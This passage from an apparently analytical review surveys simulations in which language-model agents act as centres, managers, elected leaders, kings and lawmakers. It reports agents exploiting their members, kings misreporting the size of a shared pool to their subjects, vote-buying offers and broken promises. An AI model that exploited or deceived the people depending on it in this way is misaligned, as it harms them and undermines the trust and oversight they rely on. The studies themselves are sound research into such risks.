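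A harder problem is that leaving may not be in the member's interest. In the example, an exploited member of a group of 30 has costs of 0.4 + 3 + 0.5 = 3.9 per round, while a well-treated member of a group of ten has costs of 4.2. An agent that cared only about its costs would stay despite the exploitation. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that members may prefer to stay, but they take α as given rather than deriving it from what members want.

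Polycentric governance protects members even if few of them ever move, as long as there is a well-run group they could join. A single centre costs less, at 99 per round in total for the 30 agents, compared with 117 for three groups of ten. But the model fixes the amount a centre can take, and a centre without rivals could take more. If a member's only alternative were to run its own system for 12, the single centre could take up to 8.6 from it every round before the member preferred to leave. If the member could instead join a well-run group of ten, the centre could take at most 0.8.

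Having more centres doesn't help members who can't tell which one is responsible. In *The Price of Over-Delegation*, Hoshino models work that passes through a chain of agents, where each handoff can lose context and blur responsibility for the result. A regulator decides what share of the resulting costs developers must bear, and the developers then decide how finely to divide the work. If they bear less than the full cost, they divide it too finely. A claimant whose case passes through six agents is in a different position from one who can choose among six offices, because the first may not know which agent to blame.

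Exit can also weaken voice. In Hirschman's example, the parents who care most about quality move their children from a declining state school to private schools, and the state school loses the people best able to say what had gone wrong. This can't happen in the formal model because its agents are all alike, but it could happen among real offices if the ones with the best auditors left first.

### Thirty agents choose their centres

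The formula determines which arrangements are possible, but not whether agents will find them. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested this by running their five matched pairs of simulations with 30 agents on GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of two OpenAI models in the study. In one simulation of each pair, a randomly chosen agent began as the centre of a group containing everyone. In the other, all agents began on their own. The program then picked one volunteer as a centre, and the rest could join it or stay alone.

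The simulations used κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, d = 0.4, δ = 0.99 and L = 5. With these settings, groups of three to seven are both worthwhile and accountable. Dividing all 30 agents into such groups would require at least five centres. Each simulation ran for 20 terms of five rounds.

Between terms, exploited members first had to leave their centres. Centres then decided whether to carry on, and the remaining members decided whether to stay. Free agents could volunteer to lead, and the program made one volunteer a new centre. Finally, the free agents joined a centre or chose independence. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own payoff and called exploitation "alternative treatment", so the agents never had to choose something that sounded wrong. Members saw only their own treatment and couldn't message other agents to warn them about a bad centre.

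The cycle of concentration, exploitation, exit and re-formation appeared from both starting points. As many as 14 agents joined one group to save by sharing costs, but the large groups later broke up, and small ones repeatedly lost members to competitors.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues count the terms in which at least two groups of three to seven agents existed, but don't time these phases separately. By that measure, 117 of the 200 terms were polycentric, 55 in the centralised runs and 62 in the independent ones. Each run had 8 to 15 polycentric terms out of 20, including at least two in a row. One run stayed polycentric for ten terms in a row, or 50 rounds.

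This measure can mislead in both directions. One group of 14 beside two groups of four counts as polycentric, although nearly half the agents answer to one centre, while two rival groups of twelve don't count, although members have a choice. Agents spent 24.6% of their time in groups of accountable size in the centralised runs and 29.2% in the independent ones, much less than the count of polycentric terms might suggest.

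Having a choice of centres did not help members much. After the first term, centres exploited their members in 52.9% of cases in the centralised runs and 42.2% in the independent runs, counting each member once per round. In the independent runs, centres took 91.9% of what the agents saved by sharing costs. In the centralised runs they took 104.4%, so members as a whole would have been better off alone. The starting point may have mattered, but five pairs are too few to be confident about differences of this size.

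### How much of the recovery was built in

Two of the rules made it easier for concentrated power to break up. Members always detected exploitation, and they had to leave once exploited. In the model's terms, α was 1 by design. An agent might have chosen to leave anyway, because an exploited member bore 0.6 + 0.4 plus its share of the cost, which was more than the cost of independence. But we can't tell from the simulations whether a language-model agent would notice exploitation, or whether it would leave a centre it had followed for 50 rounds.

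The agents made some of the choices that produced rival centres, but the rules also helped. Luna volunteered to lead in about 97% of the cases where it could, and members were free to reject a centre that hadn't exploited them. At every transition where anyone volunteered, the program turned one volunteer into a centre. Setting up a new centre took no resources, whereas starting a rival housing agency would take money and permission.

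Another rule favoured the centres. An agent that left a centre could not rejoin it immediately, but before each later choice it had a 50% chance of regaining the option. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues included this rule because real organisations gain new members over time, and a closed population of 30 would otherwise run out of choices. The rule also undermines the formula's assumption that members who leave never return.

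One can adapt the formula to see how much this matters. Suppose a replacement arrives exactly one term after a member leaves. The centre then bears the higher cost for L rounds instead of indefinitely, and the condition becomes

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L / d.

With the simulation's values, the largest accountable group falls from seven to two, which is below the three members needed to make a group worth joining. In the housing example with L = 2, it falls from ten to four. If a replacement arrives at the same transition, as the rules allowed, exit doesn't deter the centre at all. So although exploitation was common even in small groups, this isn't strong evidence that the agents misjudged their interests.

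### Luna and Sol

To compare models, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol, the larger model, the situations that Luna had faced. Sol saw the same history and options but not Luna's decision. The two models volunteered to lead at similar rates, Sol in 99.2% of cases and Luna in 96.5%.

Sol and Luna behaved less alike as centres. In 1,988 matched decisions, Sol began exploiting at least one new member in 41.8% of cases and Luna in 31.8%. In groups of three to seven, where the formula predicts no gain from exploitation, the rates were 31.5% for Sol and 20.8% for Luna. In larger groups they rose to 44.0% and 28.0%, but neither model's behaviour changed sharply at the size limit. When Luna did exploit, though, it targeted 82% of the members available to it, compared with 74% for Sol.

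In 440 cases, Sol exploited and Luna did not. A statistical analysis of the wording found that Luna's explanations were mainly about paying a larger share of the cost after members left, while Sol's were mainly about members coming back or new ones taking their place. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that such explanations don't establish what caused the decisions, but Sol's did fit this environment, where membership recovered. If more capable models are better at noticing when a punishment won't last, exit may deter them less than it deters weaker models.

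That isn't certain, because Sol's choices never affected what happened next. In a society where every centre ran on Sol, more members might leave and fewer might come back. The comparison also doesn't show whether centres that run on the same model tend to exploit members at the same time. If they do, a member could leave one centre and be exploited at the next too.

### Societies with trade, conquest and institutions

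In the delegation model, an agent that leaves a group is safe because nobody can attack it. *Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents* (Richards, Cowser and colleagues, 2026) studies a society where being alone can be dangerous. Its economy is a contest called the Junior High Game. The game and the basic design of its players come from *Fostering Collective Action in Complex Societies Using Community-Based Agents* (2024).

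Each player starts with some wealth and receives the same number of tokens every round. A player can give tokens to another player, which makes that player richer, use them to attack and take wealth, or keep them, which preserves its own wealth and defends it against attack. Two players who give to each other both grow richer. Tokens from a wealthy player have more effect, so wealth gives a player power. Several weak players can still overcome a strong one by attacking it together.

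An institution in this society is another player that follows preset rules. It collects fees, defends itself, punishes offences such as tax evasion or attacks on its members, and distributes what is left. Richards and colleagues can vary each of these rules. They can also make an institution "extractive", meaning it attacks non-members without cause.

The other players are programs that imitate people, rather than language models, which Richards and colleagues consider poorly suited to this kind of numerical reasoning. Skaggs and Crandall (2025), in *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics*, fitted these programs to the moves of experienced human players. Each program identifies groups from past exchanges, chooses one to support and allocates its tokens accordingly. In a test, eight participants correctly told humans from programs 56.7% of the time,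 about the same as the 57.1% expected from guessing.

The model is therefore evidence about institutions among players who behave roughly like people, and it bears on AI agents only by analogy. Even as a model of people, it goes beyond its data, because the human games had 5 to 12 players and the simulated societies have 20. Richards and colleagues also adjusted the programs to favour strategies that make a player rich, and they note that people may not choose institutions purely out of self-interest.

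### Which governments spread wealth

Richards and colleagues first gave each society a single government that already held power. They used an evolutionary search to find the rules that best served a given aim, such as equality, average wealth or the government's own wealth. The best government for each society depended on how that society began.

When all 20 players started equally rich, the search gave the government 0% to 3% of all wealth, unless the government aimed to enrich itself. The players could restrain one another, and a strong government slowed growth and increased inequality. When four of the 20 were thieves who coordinated attacks on the weakest, the best governments held 27% to 30.5%. They used this wealth to disable the thieves, then gave some back.

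Richards and colleagues based a third starting point on the distribution of wealth in Great Britain. Its Gini index was 0.59, where 0 means everyone is equally rich and values near 1 mean one player has almost everything. A government that gave equal weight to prosperity and equality held 24.5% of all wealth, charged flat fees, and redistributed by a merit rule. After 30 rounds, the Gini index averaged about 0.20, and total wealth was 38% higher than without a government.

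So a strong centre can spread wealth when the alternative is a few rich players who prey on the rest. But the balanced government stays balanced because it can't change its own rules, whereas a centre in the delegation model exploits its members whenever that seems to benefit it. When the search was for governments that maximise their own wealth, they held between 47% and 49.5% of all wealth in every society. This gives some idea of what could happen if a government could change its rules.

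### Which institutions gain support

Fourteen of the 20 players in the unequal society stood to gain from the balanced government, but the six richest started with over 76% of the wealth. To see which group would prevail, Richards and colleagues introduced two institutions that began with nothing and had to attract fee-paying members. One used rules similar to the balanced government's. The other returned wealth in proportion to members' fees, which left the distribution largely unchanged. Players could join either institution or stay out, and the simulations ran for 80 rounds.

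The redistributive institution attracted 39% of players, including 70% of the poorest class. Its rival attracted 35%, including 56% of the richest class. Yet the redistributive institution held only 3.8% of society's wealth on average, compared with 13.9% for its rival. When a member of one institution attacked a member of the other, the two institutions sometimes went to war, and the richer one usually won.

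Poor players were still much better off with the two institutions. They could trade with an institution and its members, so the share of tokens they hoarded fell from 35% to 14%, and rich players attacked them less. But inequality kept growing. The Gini index rose from 0.59 to 0.64 over 80 rounds, compared with 0.72 without institutions.

Similar redistributive rules had very different results in the two experiments. The balanced government reduced inequality sharply, but it started with almost a quarter of everyone's wealth and had no rival. The voluntary institution started with nothing, and the rich could decline to fund it. Free choice between institutions, the condition that protects members in the delegation model, here also let the wealthy avoid redistribution.

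Players also favoured institutions that were good at accumulating power. When two institutions differed only in their fees, 59% of players chose the one with higher fees and 17% the one with lower fees. A more vengeful institution attracted 47% of players, and a milder one 18%. When one of the two was extractive, 87% joined it, because staying outside was dangerous once it was strong. It then ran out of non-members to rob, and the society became prosperous. Of all the pairs that Richards and colleagues tested, this one produced the highest growth and the highest inequality, though inequality was still lower than with no institutions.

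This looks like a success by most measures of welfare, but it is also centralised control, which players maintained by joining voluntarily. A member could leave but would then become a target, so the number of members who leave such an institution would be a poor measure of how it treats them.

The extractive institution failed when another institution was already strong, because the stronger one fought back once its own members came under attack. A second centre of power therefore helps if it exists before the extractive one has grown, and it may be too late to build one afterwards. Richards and colleagues don't claim to have proved this about real societies, since very different models can produce the same results.

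### What members can see

Better detection always helps in the delegation formula because it raises α. Skaggs and Crandall (2026) found less favourable results in *Revisiting the Evolution of Cooperation in Complex Societies* when they varied what players in the Junior High Game could observe. They introduced a few players with a new strategy into a society and checked whether the strategy spread.

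When players could see only how society was doing overall, the strategy of keeping every token drove out all the others. When each player could also track how others had treated it, players who returned favours did well, and so did "parasites", which attacked one weak player until it had little left to take and then moved on to another. The parasites settled at 30% to 40% of the population.

Players who could also see how others treated third parties mostly cooperated. But players often still gained by exploiting weak ones, depending on which strategies were common at the start. Everyone could see the exploitation, and the majority had no reason to stop it. Societies dominated by exploiters were often the most productive, so someone who tracked only total output would have rated them a success.

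## Controlled games: managers, elections and unequal rights among agents

Unlike the players in the Junior High Game, language-model agents can argue, make promises and campaign for office, so they may treat their leaders differently. Researchers test this with small games, adding one office or privilege at a time and comparing the results. In a public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a common pool, and in a common-pool game they decide how much to take from one.

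### A manager who can punish

Seyedin and colleagues' Hierarchical Game is a public goods game in which five agents can contribute tokens to a common pool. An agent gets back only 0.32 of each token it contributes, so it ends up with more by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. But if nobody contributes, each agent ends the round with 20 tokens instead of the 32 it would have if everyone contributed everything.

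The manager can make freeloading a bad choice, since spending its whole punishment budget on a lone freeloader cuts that agent's earnings from 45.6 tokens to 15.6. But the manager pays for punishments out of its own earnings, and the tokens it takes from punished agents disappear, so a selfish manager would rather threaten punishment than carry it out. It also can't enrich itself by taking from workers, as a centre in the delegation model can, so the game is a weak test of whether agents would abuse a position of power for gain.

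Seyedin and colleagues tested six models. In groups with no manager and no messages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o agents contributed something in almost every turn, Grok 3 agents did so in 16% of turns, and Qwen Plus agents never did. With a manager, Grok's rate rose to 100% and Qwen's to between 56% and 76%. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that enforcement made these models cooperate.

That conclusion is doubtful, because the groups with managers could also exchange messages and the groups without them could not. When Seyedin and colleagues let agents talk without a manager, Grok contributed in 95% of turns and Qwen in 62%, so talking may explain most of the improvement. The mixed groups provide better evidence for managers, because they could still exchange messages after losing their manager but contributed less often in five of the six mixes.

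The managers rarely needed to punish workers. In one experiment, a permanent manager running on one model supervised four workers running on another. Across six such pairings of models, the average amounts spent on punishments and rewards were both zero, yet workers contributed in at least 91% of turns. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the workers may have cooperated because they could talk.

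All these figures are noisy. Seyedin and colleagues ran the silent, leaderless game in two experiments, apparently with identical rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96% of turns in one experiment and 55.5% in the other, while DeepSeek V3 went from 64% to 97%. If repeating the same condition can shift a model's result by 30 or 40 points, a difference of that size between two conditions is weak evidence of an effect on that model.

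### Pay, secrecy and private deals

A salary makes holding office more attractive. Seyedin and colleagues paid some managers 5 extra tokens per round, or 25 over a term of five rounds. Rewards triple in value when a worker receives them, so a manager could in theory buy votes cheaply by spending its whole salary on rewards, which would give its supporters 75 tokens per term.

Adding the salary led five models to offer private deals more often. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok had offered none before, and now offered 7.2, 4.2 and 1.4 per 100 turns, respectively. Qwen's rate rose from 12.0 to 26.0 and Claude's from 20.0 to 23.8. GPT-4o offered no deals with or without the salary.

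Not all of these deals were corrupt. Seyedin and colleagues define a deal offer as an exchange of votes for rewards, but in one of their examples Qwen offers to contribute 10 tokens if the other agent does the same, which is ordinary cooperation. They acknowledge that they haven't checked their categories against human judgement, so the number of genuine attempts to buy votes could be much smaller than their count.

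Bought votes were also unreliable. Agents kept only 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace to the end. Voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%. An incumbent that depended on such promises would take a big risk, although agents that kept their word more often could make elections easier to buy.

In another experiment, Seyedin and colleagues hid the manager's role in punishment and measured how often agents broke public promises about their contributions. Normally, every agent saw whom the manager punished, by how much and why. Under anonymous punishment, the target saw only that it had lost tokens. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke no promises when punishment was public, but broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% when it was anonymous. Qwen broke about 21% in both conditions.

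These changes are small for such a noisy game, and the secrecy was incomplete because only the manager could punish anyone. The measure also leaves out whether managers punish more harshly or unfairly when nobody can see them, which matters most for the abuse of power.

Private messages had a clearer effect in groups without a manager. Averaged over the six models, agents contributed in 59% of turns when they couldn't communicate, 70% when they could only send private messages, and 92% when they could only send public ones. Groups with both channels also reached 92%, so private messages did no visible harm to cooperation when agents could also make promises publicly.

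### Why managers keep winning

Any of the five agents can stand for manager, the incumbent can vote for itself, and the candidate with the most votes wins. If the incumbent gets its own vote and one other, and the remaining three agents each vote for a different challenger, the incumbent wins even though three of the five agents voted for someone else. If two of those three vote for the same challenger, the result is a tie, which the program settles at random. All three have to vote for the same challenger to be sure of removing the incumbent.

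A second vote between the incumbent and the strongest challenger would show whether a majority wants a change. Seyedin and colleagues recommend term limits, which would guarantee turnover but also remove good managers.

Incumbents must have attracted extra votes, because a split vote alone can't explain why none of the 27 same-model elections changed the manager. If every agent had voted for itself, each election would have ended in a five-way tie, and the random draw would have replaced the incumbent four times out of five. Incumbents are the only candidates with a recent record in office, and they speak in their own defence before the others campaign.

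Seyedin and colleagues also claim that leadership changes only in mixed groups, which had 4 changes in 48 elections. The numbers are too small to establish this. Suppose the type of group makes no difference, and the 4 changes fall at random among all 75 elections. The probability that all of them land in the 48 mixed elections is

48/75 × 47/74 × 46/73 × 45/72 ≈ 0.16.

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 16% of the time. If same-model groups changed managers at the same rate as mixed groups, they would still go 27 elections without a change about one time in ten.

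The calculation also treats every election as independent, which favors the claim. A game of 20 rounds has at most four elections, which share the same agents and history. In all four changes, Claude and Grok took over from each other, so the changes could have happened in just one or two games. Copies of one model are likely to share preferences about candidates, so the general worry about same-model groups is still reasonable, but these elections are weak evidence for it.

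It's also unclear whether re-electing the same manager amounts to elite closure. When every agent in a group uses the same model, voters have little reason to expect a challenger to do better than the incumbent, and they lose almost nothing by keeping the incumbent.

Something similar may be true of the mixed groups. When each model managed copies of itself, Claude's groups earned the most under every set of rules, and Grok's came second or third. Seyedin and colleagues describe Claude and Grok trading office as oscillation rather than improvement, but voters who cared about results might also alternate between two strong candidates. The earnings ranking doesn't settle this, because it partly reflects how well each model's workers cooperate.

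A better test would be to install a bad manager and count how many elections it survives. Seyedin and colleagues came close when they put Qwen in charge of four Claude workers. The workers contributed an average of 10 tokens each, compared with nearly 20 under a Grok manager. But the Qwen manager's post was permanent, so the workers could not vote it out.

### Elected leaders without powers

Elections look more useful in a fishing game. GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives a group of language-model agents a shared stock, such as the fish in a lake. In every round, each agent decides how much to take, and the remaining stock then regrows, up to a limit. If the agents take too much, the stock collapses and the game ends.

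In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim to create AgentElect. Most of their groups have eight agents and play for up to six cycles. Four agents are candidates with assigned attitudes, and the other four are neutral voters. An altruistic candidate puts the group ahead of itself, a prosocial one wants the group to do well, an individualistic one cares about its own catch, and a competitive one wants to beat the others.

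At the start of each cycle, the candidates publish plans for managing the stock and the voters elect a candidate by plurality. All eight agents then decide in private how much to take. The winner sees everyone's catch, writes a report on it that may be false, and opens a discussion. The winner can't limit anyone's catch or punish anyone.

Across 640 simulations, groups with elected leaders had 55.4% higher welfare, measured by total catch, than leaderless groups and survived 128.6% longer. Their welfare was also 16.7% higher than that of groups under a permanent leader, and they survived 35.5% longer.

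Elected leaders have an advantage over permanent ones because elections help groups avoid bad leaders. With GPT-4o and instructions to be truthful, groups with elected leaders lasted an average of 4.5 cycles, compared with 1.1 for groups with a permanent competitive leader. Groups with a permanent prosocial leader lasted 5.8 cycles and caught more fish than those with elected leaders. A group certain of getting a good leader would therefore do better without elections, but real groups usually can't be certain, so they may still want a way to reject bad leaders.

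The leaderless groups consisted entirely of neutral agents, while the groups with elections included candidates who were instructed to care about others and often fished lightly. Some of the benefit of elections may therefore come from having more considerate members. In one condition, GPT-4o agents were allowed to deceive and most of the candidates were self-interested. Groups with elections in this condition lasted 1.8 cycles, about the same as the leaderless groups.

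But considerate members can't explain all of the results. Faulkner and colleagues also tested groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents. Every leaderless group destroyed its fish stock in the first cycle, while every group with one permanent prosocial leader survived all six cycles. One agent fishing lightly can't save enough fish to make that difference, so the leader must have changed what the others did, without any power to force them. Comparing elected leaders with leaders picked by lot from the same four candidates could show what elections add.

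Faulkner and colleagues also measured influence by counting how often agents mentioned each other or invited each other to speak. In groups with one candidate of each kind, prosocial candidates had a higher average attention score than competitive ones (82.6 versus 63.4), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In groups where most candidates were self-interested, individualistic candidates scored higher than prosocial ones on a measure that gives more weight to attention from influential agents.

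So candidates that lost elections could still make themselves heard, which we wouldn't expect if leaders were silencing their rivals. However, an agent that is mentioned often may not have power, since the others might be criticising its catch. A non-significant difference also doesn't show that influence was equal.

These results are compatible with the ones from the Hierarchical Game. Faulkner and colleagues mainly measure how well groups do, while Seyedin and colleagues count how often the manager changes, and a group can do well without ever replacing its leader. The results do differ in how clearly voters distinguish between candidates. Voters in AgentElect consistently preferred prosocial and altruistic candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes.

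Several features of AgentElect's design could explain this. Its candidates have different attitudes and publish plans that reveal them, while candidates in a same-model group have little to distinguish them. It holds elections every cycle instead of every five rounds. Candidates don't vote, so an incumbent doesn't start with a vote for itself. The leader also receives no salary and has no rewards to hand out, so it has less reason to try to stay in office and less to offer its supporters.

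AgentElect is more closed than the Hierarchical Game in one respect, because only the four designated candidates can ever lead. In the groups of 20, the other 16 agents can never hold office, however often the winner changes, so turnover alone does not show how closed the system is.

### Bosses and kings

Neither game gives the leader much opportunity to take things from the others. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adds that opportunity in a simulation called SovSim, based on an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with people in 2011. Four agents, all running on the same model, share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to the original $120, so they can take a total of $60 every round without shrinking the pool. If they leave less than $12, the pool collapses.

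In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes and a quarter of what the whole group leaves. An agent that takes $3 more therefore gains $1 from what it takes and loses 75 cents from what is left, for a net gain of 25 cents. Each of the other three agents loses 75 cents.

Borah compares four versions. In the equal version, all agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. In the boss version, one agent chooses last, after seeing what the other three took, but has the same $30 limit. In the king version, one agent also chooses last but can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king first announces the size of the pool to the others, who can't check it.

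The table gives the average number of rounds that the pool survived in five runs, for six of the eleven models that Borah tested.

| Model | Equal | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
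| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Across all eleven models, the share of runs that lasted the full twelve rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals. It was 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who could misreport.

Most kings also reduced their own earnings. Suppose each of the three peasants takes $12, which leaves $84 in the pool. A king that takes all of it earns $28 and destroys the pool. If it takes $24 instead, it earns $8 plus a quarter of the remaining $60, for a total of $23, and the pool refills. It can do this for eleven rounds and take everything in the twelfth. If the peasants keep taking $12 each, it earns $281 in total, ten times as much as a king that takes everything in the first round.

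The models seemed to understand this in theory. In separate tests, each of the six chose a sustainable strategy over immediate extraction on at least 92% of questions. GPT-4o mini also correctly answered every question about how much could be taken sustainably, but as king it took almost everything in the first round. Testing what an agent knows about good government is therefore a poor substitute for observing how it governs.

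GPT-4o was much more patient. As king, it typically took about $15 per round through the eleventh round and about $75 in the twelfth and final round, when it wrote in its reasoning that sustainability no longer mattered. This fits the argument that rulers treat people well while they need them, except that the king needed the pool rather than the people, and stopped holding back once it had no more use for the pool.

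The boss's $30 limit protected the pool, even though GPT-5 bosses took about that much in every round. Each worker took about $9, which brought the total to $57, just below the $60 the pool could sustain. The boss still got more than half of the harvest. GPT-5 kings, who had no such limit, ruined the pool in about four rounds. A limit on power can work even if the powerful would exceed it whenever they could, but it won't necessarily make the distribution fair.

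The subordinates were also partly to blame. When o4-mini played under a king, the peasants took more than an equal sustainable share in every decision. They may have expected the king to take whatever they left. They couldn't talk, punish the king or leave, so their only possible response was to take more for themselves.

Kings that could lie about the size of the pool also did so in 108 of 115 rounds, and GPT-4o did so in all 40 of its rounds. Most understated the pool, which encourages peasants to take less and leaves more for the king. The pool survived an average of 0.7 fewer rounds than under a king who couldn't misreport, a difference that could be due to chance. The lies still matter because even GPT-4o, which kept the pool going in every run as an ordinary king, gave its subjects false information as soon as the rules let it.

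Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels to check whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were acting out stories about greedy kings. The results barely changed. GPT-4o still kept the pool going in all five runs, and GPT-4o mini still destroyed it almost at once.

Borah also compares the models with the human experiment, in which 19 groups played a single round and kings took an average of $18.16. In the first of their twelve rounds, GPT-4o kings took $17.40, close to the human average, while GPT-4o mini kings took $72.60.

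The resemblance is misleading because the people played only once, while GPT-4o had eleven more rounds after its first. A purely selfish human king would have taken everything. On the most plausible reading of Borah's figures, about $70 was available, and the human kings left roughly three-quarters of it. Taking the rest would have earned each of them only a little over $4, so their restraint went slightly against their interests. For GPT-4o, starting moderately was the profitable choice. Its final round is the fairer comparison, and in that round it took far more than people did.

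### Agents that write their own laws

In all these games, the researchers decide what powers a leader has. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) lets the agents decide, using a version of GovSim called GovSim-SelfGovern. Five agents running on the same model share a lake for up to twelve rounds. Each needs seven fish per round and starves if its catch and savings fall short.

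After fishing and discussion, an agent can propose a law written as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. The game tests each law on a copy of the current situation, and the ballot shows the law's immediate effects with a one-sentence summary. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round.

Rehm tested eight models under three levels of scarcity, with 40 runs for each combination of scarcity and rules. At one level, a full lake can supply 50 fish per round, more than the 35 that five agents need. There, 75.0% of groups that could make laws reached the end without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups that couldn't. The difference isn't statistically significant after Rehm corrects for making six such comparisons.

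In the middle setting, the lake's capacity falls until five agents can survive only by saving fish early. Only 5.0% of groups avoided starvation, with or without laws. In the harshest setting, the lake can eventually feed only four agents. No group avoided starvation without laws, and one in 40 did with laws.

A majority could have solved the problem by voting to expel someone, but almost never did. Across the three settings, 16.9% of all proposals would have expelled at least one agent immediately, and only 1.6% of those passed. Self-interest doesn't fully explain the refusals. In the harshest setting, agents voted for proposals that would expel them 6% of the time, but they voted for proposals that would expel only others just 18% of the time.

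Many of the proposals were drastic, which made a majority hard to assemble. In the harshest setting, 91 of the 118 proposals with immediate victims would have expelled at least two agents at once, and only one of those 91 passed. It expelled four of the five agents, including its author, and three of the four expelled agents voted for it. Because Rehm's measure doesn't count expulsion as a failure, this group counted as a success, the only one of 40 to avoid starvation, even though it had been reduced to a single member.

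Majorities were far less protective when the ballot didn't show whom a law would expel. To test this, Rehm took a law from one of the runs and varied when the expulsion would happen. Only 8.3% of voters approved the law when the expulsion was immediate and the ballot named the victim, but 54.7% approved when the expulsion came in a later round and the ballot showed no victim. Two-thirds of voters who saw only the summary of the delayed law mentioned the expulsion in their explanations, so most knew what they were voting for.

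Delaying the expulsion and leaving the victim unnamed both raised approval. A law that expelled agents immediately and showed only the number of victims won 15.0% approval, while one that delayed the expulsion and named the future victim won 32.6%. Naming the victim of a delayed law cut approval by 38.6 percentage points when the victim was the voter, but by only 5.5 points when it was another agent. With a delay and no name, voters could support the law without facing the possibility that it would expel them.

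This gives considerable power to whoever drafts laws and ballots. In the benefits agency, a supervising agent might lose a vote to dismiss a critical auditor. It could have more success proposing a general rule that, from the next quarter, removes auditors who file late reports, if it knew which auditor the rule would affect.

The wording of prompts also affected how agents voted. Rehm had agents vote on a law that would expel one named member, and added different notes to the prompt. In the harshest setting, 34% of agents approved their own expulsion when there was no note, 91% when the note described a duty to the community, and 2.5% when it told them to pursue their own interest. Whoever writes such prompts, whether the institution's director or the supplier, could influence the outcome of a vote without voting themselves.

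A note about fair procedure gave other agents more protection. It stated that expulsion requires a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which existed in this case. Averaged over all three settings, the note reduced approval for expelling another agent by 28 percentage points. Telling voters that the expelled agent would die reduced it by 10. If this holds more widely, writing procedural rules into agents' instructions might restrain majorities more than appeals to compassion would.

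Rehm also tried three changes to the voting system in the harshest setting. One gave agents extended reasoning before they made proposals and voted. Another let a single "dictator" enact laws without a vote. In the third, the group started with a shared reserve of 100 units, which it could distribute only by passing a law.

| Arrangement | Runs without starvation, out of 40 | Expulsion laws passed | Average number of agents left in runs that lasted twelve rounds |
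|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority vote | 1 | 5 of 147 | 1.8 |
| Majority vote with extended reasoning | 11 | 47 of 156 | 2.2 |
| Dictator | 6 | 32 of 32 | 1.7 |
| Majority vote with a reserve | 11 | 5 of 49 | 4.3 |

The dictators did somewhat better than ordinary voters at preventing starvation, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Two models, Qwen 3.5 122B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accounted for all six of the dictators' successes. When a dictator's group lasted twelve rounds, it had fewer than two agents left on average, although a well-managed lake could have fed four. Groups with ordinary voting ended up about as small, so the dictators weren't clearly more ruthless. The reserve kept most members in the group, because agents seldom proposed expelling anyone when there was enough to share.

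Extended reasoning also prevented starvation, but by making majorities more willing to expel members. They passed 30% of proposed expulsion laws, compared with 3% under ordinary voting. Better reasoning may therefore make a group more effective while weakening the protection a minority gets from its colleagues' reluctance to expel it. The software blocked any law that would have expelled a dictator, so the other agents could not retaliate that way.

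## Simulated governments: do charters and divided powers restrain agents?

Agents in small games respond mainly to what they can gain and who can remove them. Human states also use written principles that even a majority should respect, and they divide power among bodies that can check one another. Researchers have started to test both restraints in simulated governments staffed by AI agents. They usually call the written principles a charter or a constitution.

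### A parliament of troubled characters

Srinivasan and Patapati (2025), in *Democracy-in-Silico*, simulate a small state with 17 agents, including ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister and a media outlet. DeepSeek-R1 plays most of the roles. Each run lasts ten legislative sessions and includes two crises. The budget falls short by 40% in the fourth session, and water runs short in the ninth, amid rumours that a council member is diverting supplies to political allies.

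Every agent has a persona with a formative trauma, a worst fear and a hidden agenda. The persona also lists words that make the agent lose its composure and circumstances in which it would abandon its principles.

Elections use either first-past-the-post or proportional representation. Legislators either debate freely or work with a mediator, played by GPT-4o, which looks for common ground and drafts a compromise. The charter is either minimal, requiring little more than a debate before each majority vote, or full. The full charter adds principles to the prompts of legislative and executive agents, instructing them to give the opposition access to the agenda, not to manipulate procedure in favour of incumbents, and to put public welfare before their faction's survival. It also requires public voting records and a supermajority for changes in procedure.

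The main measure is the Power-Preservation Index. A program scans speeches, bills and media reports for language that fits one of eight categories, such as banning the minority party from a debate, bypassing the legislature or suspending civil liberties. It rates each match as low, medium or high in severity, and the index is the severity-weighted total. The paper doesn't give the weights, but if they were 1, 2 and 3, one proposal to ban a party could count as much as three mild remarks. The paper also doesn't explain whether the index adjusts for how much the agents talk.

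The paper reports three combinations of rules, all with first-past-the-post elections.

| Average per run | Minimal charter, free debate | Full charter, free debate | Full charter, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Preservation Index | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Change in citizen welfare | -0.21 | +0.05 | +0.18 |
| Polarisation | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The full charter appears to halve power-seeking language, and the mediator appears to halve it again. But these results don't show whether a mediator would have done as well under the minimal charter, because they don't include that combination.

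The records also conflict. The table's figures are supposed to be averages over several runs, but the configuration in the appendix specifies one run per combination. The paper's main example of successful mediation under the full charter comes from a log whose file name contains "minimal charter". If the file name is right, the mediator calmed the debate without the full charter.

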